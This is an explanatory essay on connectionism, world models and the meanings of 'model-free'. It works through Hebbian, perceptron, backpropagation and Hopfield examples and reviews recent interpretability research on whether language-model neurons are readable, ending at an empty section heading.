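# Connectionism and model-free methods: modelling the brain and mind rather than the world

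## What connectionism, world models and "model-free" mean

Connectionism is the view that thinking is the activity of many simple linked units, and that the strengths of the links store what the system knows. Philosophers and psychologists debate it as a theory of the human mind. Engineers have also built on it by linking such units into the artificial neural networks behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and game-playing programs. The competing tradition, symbolic AI, builds machines from explicit symbols and rules that describe facts about the world.

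A connectionist who wants to build an intelligent machine tends to imitate the brain, which learns, without building in a description of the world. People often call this approach "model-free", but the term has at least three meanings, and two people who disagree about model-free systems may be using different ones.

A courier who is new to a city works from a street map, which anyone can read and correct if a street name is wrong. Another courier has ridden the same rounds there for twenty years and turns left at the fountain without thinking about it. Her knowledge of the city is somewhere in her nervous system, and she could not write most of it down.

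The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the "classical" account of the mind, which symbolic AI follows. On this account, a mind stores information as strings of symbols and thinks by producing new strings under the instructions of a program. Connectionists hold that the information lies in the strengths of a network's connections, and that thinking is a graded, shifting pattern of activity across the network. "Implementational" connectionists believe that the brain's network runs a symbolic processor, so both descriptions are true at different levels. "Radical" connectionists want to drop symbol processing from the science of mind altogether. Some hybrid designs build symbolic elements into networks.

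### Units, weights and training

A unit is a very simple calculator, loosely the counterpart of a neuron. Its activation is a number that gives how strongly it is "on". A weight is the number that gives the strength of a connection between two units, the counterpart of a synapse's strength. To find its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of each sender by the weight on the connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

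activation = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …)

Each *a* is a sender's activation, and each *w* is the weight on its connection. The function might map the total to a value between 0 and 1, or keep the unit off until the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose one unit in the old hand's head triggers the left turn at the fountain, and it receives input from two others, "parcel for the market" with a weight of 0.9 and "street under water" with a weight of −1.5. On a dry day the total is 0.9 and the unit comes on. In a flood the total is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 and the unit stays off. Units in real networks rarely have such tidy meanings. All the units do much the same sum, so whether a network can do a job depends mainly on its weights.

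Training sets a network's weights. In the most widely used supervised method, backpropagation, the network starts with random weights and receives an example for which the right answer is known. The training program compares the network's answer with the right one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It then repeats this with more examples, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other methods need no right answers. Hebbian learning, for instance, strengthens connections between units that are active together. Both kinds of method set the weights without anyone writing down a rule about markets or floods.

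### Policies and world models

Reinforcement learning has the clearest vocabulary for describing what a network's knowledge is about, as opposed to how the network stores it. It is the branch of AI in which a system (an "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each moment, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the state changes.

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it more precisely as a mapping from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. When the old hand is at the fountain with a parcel for the market, her policy gives turning left a probability close to 1.

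A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes, including in response to actions. It can be written as *p*(next state | present state, action), the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action. The newcomer uses his map as a world model when he puts a finger on the fountain, traces a left turn and finds the market. He can plan by trying five routes this way before he sets off. In *Model-Based RL*, a set of McGill University lecture slides, a policy corresponds to reflex or habit, a function from state and action to next state corresponds to thinking, and a value function, which estimates how good a state or action will turn out to be, corresponds to emotion or intuition.

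When the city closes the bridge, the newcomer crosses it off the map and plans a new route. If the old hand relies only on habit, she rides up to the barrier, and may do so for several mornings until she forms a new habit. If she instead takes a sensible detour at once, she seems to have learned a map of the city from twenty years of riding.

That possibility requires a distinction between explicit and implicit world models. An explicit world model is a separate, identifiable part of a system, whether people wrote it or the system learned it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the designers determine where such a model is and how the system acquires it, so there is no mystery about either. An implicit world model is one that a network or its behaviour encodes although nobody designed a part to hold it, so researchers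 have to look for it.

Authors disagree about how much the term "world model" should cover. Zhu defines it broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition is reasonable for an introduction to a diverse field, but it is too broad for the debate between connectionists and their critics. Nearly any competent network would have a world model under this definition, so the two sides would have little to disagree about.

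### Three senses of "model-free"

In reinforcement learning, "model-free" has a technical meaning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model-based agent as one that first estimates from data how states change and what rewards follow, then uses that estimate to plan. A model-free agent skips the estimate and learns the values and the policy directly. The standard example is Q-learning, which keeps a score for each action in each state and updates the scores from experience.

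The same work proposes a memory test, under which an algorithm is model-free if it needs substantially less storage than the full model. If the city has 1,000 junctions with four possible turns at each, a complete transition model has an entry for every combination of junction, turn and next junction. That is 1,000 × 4 × 1,000, or four million numbers, though most would be zero in a real city. A table of how good each turn is at each junction has only 4,000 numbers.

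Even this technical distinction is blurry. Many model-free methods store past experiences in a replay buffer and continue to learn from them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that this store can itself count as a model of the environment, and that learning from it resembles planning. Model-free agents lack an explicit world model by definition, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, but an agent's network may still have learned to predict consequences internally. "Model-free" in this sense describes how people built and trained the agent, and leaves open what it has learned. The paper therefore counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and chooses its actions accordingly, whether or not it has an explicit model.

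Monica Anderson, a Silicon Valley researcher who works outside universities and, according to her *Monica Anderson Biography*, has no academic publications, uses "model-free" differently. A podcast description on Podbean defines her "Model Free Methods" as those in which the system learns all its models of the problem domain and programmers supply none. "Model" is a broad term here, and in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it includes scientific theories, equations, superstitions and traditional computer programs. In *Experimental Epistemology*, Anderson argues that people must normally discard the irrelevant parts of a messy situation before any equation can apply to it, and that AI research should concentrate on getting machines to do this themselves.

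So a model-free system in Anderson's sense may contain many models, as long as it built them itself. If a machine rode around the city, drew its own street map and planned its routes on it, it would be model-free by Anderson's definition, but a reinforcement learning researcher would call it a clear case of model-based learning.

The most radical sense of "model-free" comes from robotics. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Rodney Brooks (1991) divided a robot's control system into independent "activity producers", each of which connects perception directly to action, with no shared internal picture of the world. A courier who worked this way would have neither a map nor a memory of the city. She would follow the tram lines, swerve around obstacles and stop when she smelled bread. Brooks's robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices, but they were hardly model-free in Anderson's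 sense, since engineers had designed their behaviours by hand.

Classifying four familiar kinds of system by all three senses shows that a system's classification in one sense does little to determine its classification in the others. The expert system is a program that applies rules written by specialists. The Q-learner stores its scores in a table, without a neural network. The language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text.

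| System | Plans with no transition model (reinforcement learning) | People supply no model of the problem (Anderson) | Holds no internal representation of the world (Brooks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Usually yes: its rules lead from facts to conclusions without look-ahead | No: people write all the rules | No: it stores facts as symbols |
| Table-based Q-learner | Yes | In part: it learns the scores, but people draw up the list of states and actions | No, though the representation is thin: a label for the present state |
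| Go program that searches with the known rules | No: it looks ahead move by move | No: people supply the rules of the game | No: it keeps the board in memory |
| Language model | Yes by design; whether it has an implicit transition model is in dispute | Largely yes: people supply text and a network design | No: researchers can read geographical facts from its internal activity |

The expert system is the odd entry because it is what Anderson wants to get away from, yet a typical one doesn't predict what any action leads to. Reinforcement learning researchers would not normally call it "model-free", since it does not learn from reward. Explicit symbols and a world model are different things, so a critic who asks for one is not necessarily asking for the other.

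Go is easier to classify because its rules fix exactly which position follows each move. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives having such a transition model already as the condition for look-ahead planning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) contrasts agents that have a perfect model, and often plan by tree search, with agents that neither have nor learn one. A Go program that is given the rules may still learn strategy through training, including which positions are promising.

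Training in a simulator is another mixed case. Engineers often train an agent in a simulated environment whose physics they wrote in code. The agent usually acts in the simulator without using it to plan, so the algorithm is still model-free as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* uses the term. But the engineers have supplied a detailed model of the problem, which, by Anderson's definition, a model-free method avoids.

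### Knowing where one is and knowing what comes next

The old hand may know that she is at the fountain, and this knowledge is a representation of the present state. She may also know that a left turn from the fountain leads to the market. This knowledge is a transition model, and the name "world model" is best kept for it. Much confusion about neural networks comes from taking evidence that a network represents the present state as evidence that it has a transition model.

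Li and colleagues use the name for the first. They deliberately do not require any ability to simulate the results of actions; it is enough that the network represents the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. Their definition runs as follows. The world produces an input through some process of observation, α. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into internal activity. A simple function *g* then reads a simplified description off that activity. Let φ be the function that gives the correct simplified description directly from the world. The network contains a "world model" in their sense if the two routes agree:

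φ(world) = *g*(*f*₁(α(world)))

For the experienced courier, α is what reaches her eyes, *f*₁ is how her brain processes it, and φ gives the junction where she is standing. The equation holds if a simple function *g* of her brain activity always gives the right junction. In practice *g* is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probe has to be simple because a sufficiently complex one could work out the fact itself, and we would wrongly attribute the result to the network. Li and colleagues also say that the network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function could read the same fact directly from the input. For example, if the courier's delivery slip already lists grid coordinates, finding them in her brain activity tells us very little about what she has learned.

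Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed, and did so as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time. The unit represents the writer's present state of mind, but the finding doesn't show that the network could predict how the writer's mood would change after, for example, a refund.

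A transition model has to answer that kind of question about actions. A man who watches traffic from a café window for a year may predict very well which cars will appear next, without knowing what would happen if he stepped into the road. Zhu separates passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to what the agent does. A policy predicts the action from the situation, a forward model predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, and an inverse model infers the action from the situations before and after it. All three are conditional probabilities derived from one joint distribution over actions and observations, so one network trained on enough material may learn some of each. Zhu makes this point about language models, whose training text is full of descriptions of what people did and what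 happened next.

Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a system has a world model. Some test its behaviour and say it has one if its predictions are accurate enough. Li and colleagues insist on examining its internals. They give the example of a noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every sequence of moves in a stored list. It predicts the next board perfectly, but they find it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Their objection seems right for noughts and crosses but is weaker for a city or a conversation, where no list could be long enough and a system that keeps predicting well must be compressing its experience somehow.

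### The points in dispute

Researchers agree that networks can learn useful habits, but they disagree about how closely an artificial network resembles a brain and whether the resemblance is a reason to expect intelligence from it. They also disagree about what training produces. Some think that large networks superficially mimic their training data, while others think that they build models of the process that generated it. A related, more theoretical question is whether an agent could be competent across many tasks without encoding somewhere how its world responds to its actions.

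The closed bridge is an example of what engineers call a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Critics of connectionism expect learned patterns to fail under such shifts in ways that a correct map would not.

The two camps disagree most sharply about what makes an AI system trustworthy. In an interview summarised in Provoke.fm's *Holistic Principles and AI*, Anderson says that alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want) is trivial, and that malevolent behaviour has to be programmed in on purpose. The opposing camp holds that people can rely on a powerful system only if it has an explicit world model that they can inspect and check its plans against before it acts.

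## How a network stores patterns in its connections

A street map shows a closed bridge in one place, where anyone can find and change it, while a network stores that fact somewhere among its weights. Whether a person could find it there, or change it without disturbing anything else, depends on how learning stores knowledge in the weights. The basic mechanisms are simple enough to work through by hand.

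### From fixed wiring to learning

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that units which add up their inputs and fire above a threshold can do logic. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both connections. If its threshold is 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is on, so it computes "or". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCulloch and Pitts already expected such networks to be more useful for messier work, such as recognising distorted patterns.

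Someone still had to choose the weights. The encyclopedia gives the example of a network with 100 input units for animal features, such as "has hooves" or "swims", and 100 output units for kinds of animal. If every input connects to every output, there are 10,000 weights to set.

The idea behind Hebbian learning comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed it for real neurons in 1949. Connectionists turned it into a formula:

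change in weight = *r* × *a*ᵢ × *a*ᵤ

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of the sending unit, *a*ᵤ is the activation of the receiving unit, and *r* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In the animal network, a trainer switches on the features of a donkey together with the "donkey" output, and every connection between two active units gains a little weight. After enough examples, the features alone switch on the correct animal's output. Real synapses may or may not follow this rule.

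Hebb's rule keeps adding weight even when the network already gets the answer right. Horses and donkeys share most of their features, so training the network on donkeys also strengthens connections that are active when a horse appears. Learning one association can therefore disrupt others, which connectionists call catastrophic interference. For some tasks, good weights also exist but Hebb's rule doesn't find them.

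Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learns from its mistakes instead. It has one layer of adjustable connections, and the rule for changing them includes the right answer:

change in weight = *r* × (desired activation − actual activation) × *a*ᵢ

Suppose the "horse" unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives a total of 0.4 from two active inputs when a horse appears. It stays off when it should be on, so the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of each active connection rises by 0.1, the total rises to 0.6, and the unit comes on. The next horse causes no change, because the error is 0. If the unit comes on for a goat, the error is −1 and the weights of the active connections fall. Connections from inactive inputs stay the same, because they added nothing to the total.

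Rosenblatt proved the perceptron convergence theorem, which states that this procedure eventually gets every example right if some set of weights can. He thought the perceptron would begin the decline of logic-based accounts of the mind, but it turned out that no such weights exist for some very simple tasks.

### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

A staircase light often has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. Could a single threshold unit control the light? Let the switches be inputs with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and let the unit come on when its total is greater than a threshold θ. It then has to satisfy four conditions:

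- Both switches down, light off: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first up, light on: *w*₁ > θ
- Only the second up, light on: *w*₂ > θ
- Both up, light off: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four conditions and no learning rule can find any that do.

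The same thing can be seen by drawing the four switch positions as the corners of a square. A threshold unit divides the square with one straight line and comes on for everything on one side of it. The two "on" corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and exclusive-or is the simplest case. A network with an extra layer can compute it. One hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) computes "or" and another computes "and", using the thresholds from McCulloch and Pitts's example. The output unit weights the "or" unit by 1 and the "and" unit by −1, and has a threshold of 0.5. With one switch up, its total is 1, so the light is on. With both up, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the light is off.

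But Rosenblatt's rule could not train the hidden units, because their desired activations are unknown. Minsky and Papert speculated that networks with a hidden layer could never learn the right weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their book helped bring about the loss of connectionists' research funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and that symbolic AI dominated the field for over a decade.

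### How backpropagation trains hidden units

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought the solution, backpropagation, to wide attention in 1986. It calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the network's error, and uses that figure in place of the difference between desired and actual activation in Rosenblatt's rule.

Learning through small weight changes needs units that respond smoothly. A unit with a sharp threshold usually gives exactly the same output after a tiny change to a weight, so the result doesn't show whether the weight should go up or down. An S-shaped function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, always has some slope. For the usual S-shaped function, the slope is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the unit's activation.

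Each output unit gets an error signal δ (delta):

δ = (desired activation − actual activation) × slope

The error signal of a hidden unit comes from the units to which it sends its activation. Each of their error signals counts in proportion to the weight on the connection:

δ of hidden unit = slope × (*w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + …)

Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate, the δ of the receiving unit and the activation of the sending unit. In a deeper network, the calculation continues backwards layer by layer to the input.

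Suppose an output unit has an activation of 0.7 and should have 1. Its slope is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so its δ is 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063. A hidden unit with an activation of 0.6 connects to it with a weight of 0.5. The hidden unit's slope is 0.24, and its δ is 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.063, or about 0.0076. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight between the two rises by about 0.019, and the weight on a fully active input to the hidden unit rises by about 0.004. Both changes bring the output slightly nearer to 1.

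Rosenblatt's guarantee does not extend to backpropagation, which reduces the error in small steps and can stop at weights that no small change would improve, even when much better ones exist. In practice, backpropagation has worked well enough to train today's language models.

Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit will stand for. The staircase network can learn hidden units for "or" and "and", but other pairs would also work, and which pair it learns depends partly on its random starting weights. In a large network, people have to examine the hidden units to find out what they respond to.

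### A memory worked by hand

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories with no hidden units and no training on errors. Every unit connects to every other, and the weight is the same in both directions. Each unit is either +1 or −1. To update, a unit adds up its weighted inputs. It becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative, and keeps its value if the total is zero. Units update one at a time until none of them changes.

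Four units can stand for things the experienced courier might notice about a place: running water, tram lines, cobbles and the smell of bread. The fountain square has water and cobbles but no tram lines or smell of bread, so its pattern is (+1, −1, +1, −1). The network stores this pattern by setting each weight to the product of the values of the two units it connects. Water and cobbles are both +1, so the weight between them is (+1) × (+1) = +1. Water is +1 and tram lines are −1, so the weight between them is (+1) × (−1) = −1. This is Hebb's rule with a learning rate of 1, extended so that opposite values lower the weight between two units.

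One foggy morning the courier mistakes a wet gutter for tram lines. The second unit flips and the network starts from (+1, +1, +1, −1). The second unit's connections to water, cobbles and bread have weights −1, −1 and +1, so its total is:

(−1 × +1) + (−1 × +1) + (+1 × −1) = −3

The total is negative, so the unit returns to −1, restoring the pattern. While the error is present, the other three units have totals of +1, +1 and −1. Each total has the same sign as its unit's current value, so only the incorrect unit changes, whichever unit updates first.

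Hopfield borrowed a quantity from physics to show that the network always settles. The energy *E* of a state adds up, over every pair of units, the weight times the two units' values, and reverses the sign:

*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ (each pair *i*, *j* counted once)

Each *s* is a unit's value. In the stored pattern all six pairs contribute −1, so the energy is −6. In the foggy state the three pairs that involve the tram-line unit have changed sign and cancel the other three, so the energy is 0. Restoring the unit lowers the energy to −6. An update can never raise the energy, because a unit changes only to match the sign of its total, which lowers its share of the sum. The network has a finite number of states (16 here), so it must eventually reach one where no single change lowers the energy further. A stored memory is one such state, and recall is the series of updates that brings the network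 to it.

The network can also recall a pattern from a partial cue. Suppose the courier hears water and notices nothing else, so the first unit is +1 and the other three start at 0. Tram lines get a total of −1 and switch to −1. Cobbles then get +2 and switch to +1, and bread gets −3 and switches to −1, which completes the stored pattern for the square. The network can find a pattern from any sufficiently large part of its content, whereas an ordinary computer memory finds an item by its address. It also settles equally well on the mirror image, (−1, +1, −1, +1), which nobody stored, and it ends up there if three of the four units start out wrong.

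### Interference, limits and damage

To store more places, add their products to the weights that are already there. The courier next learns a tram stop by the canal (+1, +1, −1, −1), then a canal-side bakery (+1, −1, −1, +1), and finally the market (+1, +1, +1, +1), which has everything. The weights develop as follows:

| Connection | After the square | After the tram stop | After the bakery | After the market |
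|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and tram lines | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Water and cobbles | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Water and bread | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Tram lines and cobbles | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Tram lines and bread | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cobbles and bread | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With two places stored, both are still stable, but the foggy reading (+1, +1, +1, −1) now differs from each by one unit. The network settles on the square if the tram-line unit updates first, and on the tram stop if the cobbles unit does. Storing the third place makes every weight −1, so every state with two features present and two absent is stable. When the fourth is stored, the contributions cancel, leaving every weight at 0 and none of the places stored.

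Larger networks can store more patterns. Suppose a network of *N* units stores *P* random patterns and is currently in one of them. That pattern's contribution to the connections pushes each unit toward its correct state with a strength of about *N*. The other patterns push at random, with a combined strength of typically about √(*NP*), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(*N*/*P*). With 1,000 units and 20 patterns, the ratio is about 7 and errors almost never occur. With 138 patterns, it is about 2.7, and roughly one unit in 280 switches to the wrong state at the first update. Those errors then add noise to the input of the other units.

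Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that a network of *N* units can store at most about 0.138*N* random patterns. Just below this limit, the network recalls each pattern with a percent or two of its units wrong, and above it the errors multiply until recall collapses. For nearly every pattern to be recalled perfectly, the limit is about *N*/(2 ln *N*), which is 72 patterns for 1,000 units. Even at the higher limit, a network of 1,000 units needs almost half a million connections to store 138 patterns, which a plain list could hold in 138,000 binary digits. The extra connections let the network recall a pattern from a partial or damaged cue.

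Losing some connections does much less harm than losing part of a list. In the first example, three connections each pushed the mistaken tram-line unit towards −1. If any one of them is cut, the unit's total is −2, which still corrects it. In the network with 1,000 units and 20 memories, cutting half the connections at random lowers the ratio of signal to noise only from about 7 to 5. Cutting 80% lowers it to about 3.2, and even then fewer than one unit in a thousand goes wrong at the first update. Connectionists call this pattern graceful degradation, and Flusberg and McClelland (2014), in *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind*, point to a similar one in people with brain damage, whose abilities often decline gradually instead of vanishing.

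In a Hopfield network, "stored everywhere" is close to literally true, because each weight is a sum with a term from every memory. Nobody can recover the terms from the sum. After the network learns the tram stop, the weight between water and cobbles is 0, as it was before the network learned anything, because the terms from the two memories cancel. The network also stores only what places are like. It can complete a picture of the present place, but it has no transition model, so it can't predict where a left turn would take the courier.

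### Distributed representation

The revival of connectionism is usually dated to 1986, when Rumelhart, James McClelland and the PDP Research Group published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The first set out techniques, and the second contained models of particular abilities, including speech recognition, memory and learning the past tense. A chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the standard account of distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items. The alternative is a local code, with one unit for each item.

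Ten on-off units can represent ten items under a local code, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. The group cared more about similarity than about the number of patterns. If the patterns for "horse" and "donkey" share most of their active units, whatever the network learns about horses also applies to donkeys, without any rule about hoofed animals. The network generalises from one item to another because they share connections, but this overlap also makes it confuse them, which was the problem under Hebb's rule.

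The group also changed the idea of what a rule or a concept is. Writing almost thirty years after the volumes, Flusberg and McClelland treat grammatical rules and schemas (general frameworks, such as one for what happens in a restaurant) as approximate descriptions of what a network does, not necessarily as parts of it. They add that a network's activity at a given moment is fairly accessible, but the knowledge in its weights is tacit, and no single weight stands for anything in the world.

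Connectionists never had to use distributed coding. McClelland and Rumelhart's own earlier model of reading has a separate unit for each word, with connections that let letters and words influence each other. It explains how people can read the same ambiguous shape as an H in "the" and an A in "cat".

Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) argues that the concepts people can name, such as "coffee", correspond to patterns over many units, while individual units stand for finer features that ordinary language has no words for. In Smolensky's example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, with a curved side and a flat brown surface. This differs from the pattern for coffee in a tin. On this view, explicit rules describe thinking roughly as Newton's mechanics describes matter.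 They are accurate enough for many purposes, but the exact laws hold at the level of the units. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in the same year that such patterns lack the structure that thought requires.

The 1986 definition leaves open the possibility of finding out what each unit does. Smolensky's account makes that much less likely, because he holds that the units do not correspond to anything people have a name for. Until recently, the evidence from large networks seemed to favour his account.

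### What single neurons do in large networks

Researchers who study the insides of language models usually call the hidden units "neurons". Early studies found that many neurons were "polysemantic", meaning that each responded to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited one in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition. A layer with *n* neurons can hold only *n* completely independent patterns, but it can hold far more that are nearly independent. A network could therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different pattern for each, with some crosstalk between them, much as in a Hopfield network. Unrelated concepts would then share neurons merely because they rarely occur together, and looking at single neurons would be nearly useless. Many researchers turned to sparse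 autoencoders, second networks trained to separate the first network's activity into more readable parts.

In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. Each neuron has two "poles" because its activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

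Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that grow new branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage, the neuron for cats and cars similarly detects a V shape found in both.

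The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining the image network. The last layer of the original had almost no readable neurons. After Cammarata updated the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. This tests, although only in image networks, the superposition account's prediction that the smallest networks would mix unrelated concepts the most because they have the least room.

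The 90% figure for language models is less certain, because it depends on how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its critics include Chris Potts of Stanford, who thinks it is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Hilton's claim is compatible with Cammarata's, since researchers could know what most of the parts do and still understand very little about how they work together.

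Other studies test the idea more directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a computation can be described with as few active parts using plain neurons as using sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would be unlikely if they merely summarised past examples. The team still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

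*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not count a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

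These results count against Smolensky's expectation that units would have no nameable meaning, at least for language models. They do not show that networks use a local code, because a single prediction draws on many neurons, even if most of them have a describable function. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's expert neurons, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. (The "experts" are sub-networks, of which this kind of model uses only a few for each token.) A small share can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons per token.

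The connections may also be harder to read than the neurons. In a language model, neurons pass information to each other through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The stream has far fewer numbers than the model has neurons, so the pressure to share space is greater there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in this stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their argument about weights does not depend on that. They argue that even if every component were perfectly readable, a narrow shared channel would produce strong connections between unrelated parts, and that these connections are useless or harmful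 to the model. A researcher who read the weights like a wiring diagram would therefore find links that play no real role.

Shone and Dunlap's work on facts comes closest to the problem of the closed bridge. They switched off neurons to see what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong, and they usually had to switch off many. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could see where the model stored it. This suggests that someone correcting a fact in such a network could probably find the relevant neurons, but would have to change many of them, most of which would also have other functions.

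## The case for modelling the brain and leaving the world unmodelled

Correcting a fact in a network is harder than correcting a street map, because it may mean changing many neurons that also do other work. Connectionists accept this disadvantage because, although streets are easy to map, they doubt that anyone could write down most of what an intelligent system has to know. They would rather build something that learns it, as a brain does.

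The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an industrial engineer, made the case at length in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They trace AI back to two rival programmes of the 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used computers to manipulate symbols that stood for things in the world, and they hypothesised that any intelligent system must do the same. They took problem solving as their typical case of intelligence and relied on logic. Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, used computers to simulate neurons. He took learning as his typical case and relied on statistics.

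### Rosenblatt's argument about specification

An engineer who designs a lift can write down what it has to do. It must go to the floor whose button someone presses, and it must never move with its doors open. Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that symbolic researchers treated intelligent behaviour in the same way, as something "relatively easy to specify". He thought it "both easier and more profitable" to lay down exact rules for a physical system and then investigate how it behaves. His argument, in steps, is roughly this:

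1. To design a machine by logic, an engineer needs an exact description of the behaviour it should produce.
2. For intelligent behaviour, that description is very hard to write.
3. A network of simple units, with a rule for changing its weights, is easy to describe exactly.
4. Researchers can find out by mathematics and experiment what such a network comes to do.

AI researchers should therefore specify the network and leave the behaviour to learning.

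Rosenblatt's rivals wanted to know what logical structure a system must have to show some property X. He wanted to know "what kind of a system can evolve property X", and he believed that researchers could often answer this without answering his rivals' question. For example, his convergence theorem shows that a perceptron will find the right weights if they exist, and proving it doesn't require knowing what those weights are.

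This argument leaves open whether a network that is easy to describe will ever become intelligent. By the late 1950s Rosenblatt was calling the perceptron a machine "capable of having original ideas", which didn't help his case, since researchers still needed a great deal of calculation to make one tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Newell and Simon's programs were already proving theorems in logic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus nevertheless blame prejudice for much of the perceptron's defeat. They point out that the mathematics in Minsky and Papert's book covered only one-layer perceptrons and did not address Rosenblatt's chapters on machines with more layers. Minsky and Papert also said openly that they wanted to dispel a "holistic" misconception.

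Rosenblatt turned out to be right about the method, at least. The design and training rule of a language model fit into a fairly short computer program, but nobody could have written an exact description of the conversations the model can hold.

### Why a list of facts might never be enough

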